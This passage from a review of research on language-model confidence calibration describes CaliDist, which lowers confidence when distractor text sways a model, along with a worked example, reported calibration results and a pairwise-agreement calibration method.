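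Shi and colleagues trained language models to refuse damaged text and measured accuracy on datasets other than the training set, but they tested only mathematics and did not measure calibration. Damani and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration in other domains, but their reward did not require the model to express doubt when evidence was missing. Neither study trained a model on intact HotpotQA questions alone, so the effect of removing the paragraphs remains unknown. These experiments do not show whether training a large model to be unsure on damaged text would help or harm its accuracy on valid questions from new domains.

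### Using distraction to adjust confidence

Perturbing the input can improve a language model's confidence estimates without training the model. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) repeats a question with distracting text and lowers the model's confidence if the model reacts strongly. The distractor can be a claim that a different answer is correct ("Wikipedia claims the answer is…"), a question about whether another answer might be right, or a misleading sentence inserted into the original text.

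The method adds at least one distractor for each label that the model did not choose. It then calculates two quantities:

μ = the sum of the model's confidence in every changed answer, divided by the number of distractors

δ = the absolute difference between its original confidence and its average confidence with distractors

The reliability score is (1 − μ) / δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.90. It changes its answer after one distractor, with a confidence of 0.80, and keeps its original answer after another, with a confidence of 0.70. Then μ is 0.40, δ is 0.15 and the score is 4. If the model had kept its answer both times, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.86, the score would have been about 33.

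The method rescales the score, converts it to a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor. Fitting this conversion requires 200 labelled examples from the task. The method doesn't change the answers, so accuracy stays the same. Since the factor cannot exceed 1, the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.07 across six language models and seven classification tasks. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.263 to between 0.038 and 0.052, depending on the type of distractor, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.241. The model's AUROC also rose on all four tasks where they measured it, for example from 0.70 to 0.78 on CommonsenseQA. Lowering every confidence by the same proportion could not have changed AUROC, so the model's reaction to distractors contains information about which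 answers are wrong.

Calibration improved more for confidence based on token probabilities than for confidence stated in words. For GPT-4o-mini, ECE based on token probabilities fell from 0.206 to between 0.028 and 0.041, while ECE for stated confidence started at 0.119 and ended between 0.109 and 0.122. Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar. The formula may partly explain the difference. Stated confidence often takes a few round values, so δ can be exactly zero, which makes the score so large that rescaling pushes nearly all the other scores to the bottom of the range.

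Like the confidence penalty, CaliDist uses a model's response to changed text. A large fall in confidence is desirable under the penalty because the change has destroyed the question. In CaliDist the question is still answerable, so a large reaction is a warning sign. CaliDist also never trains the model on distractors, so the model has no opportunity to learn to detect them.

Another signal is whether two sampled answers to the same question agree. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between such pairs across many questions to learn how to convert features of a single response into a confidence score. This step needs no correct answers, and the method then needs only one response to each new question. It can't correct an error that the model repeats consistently, because two identical wrong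 answers count as agreement.
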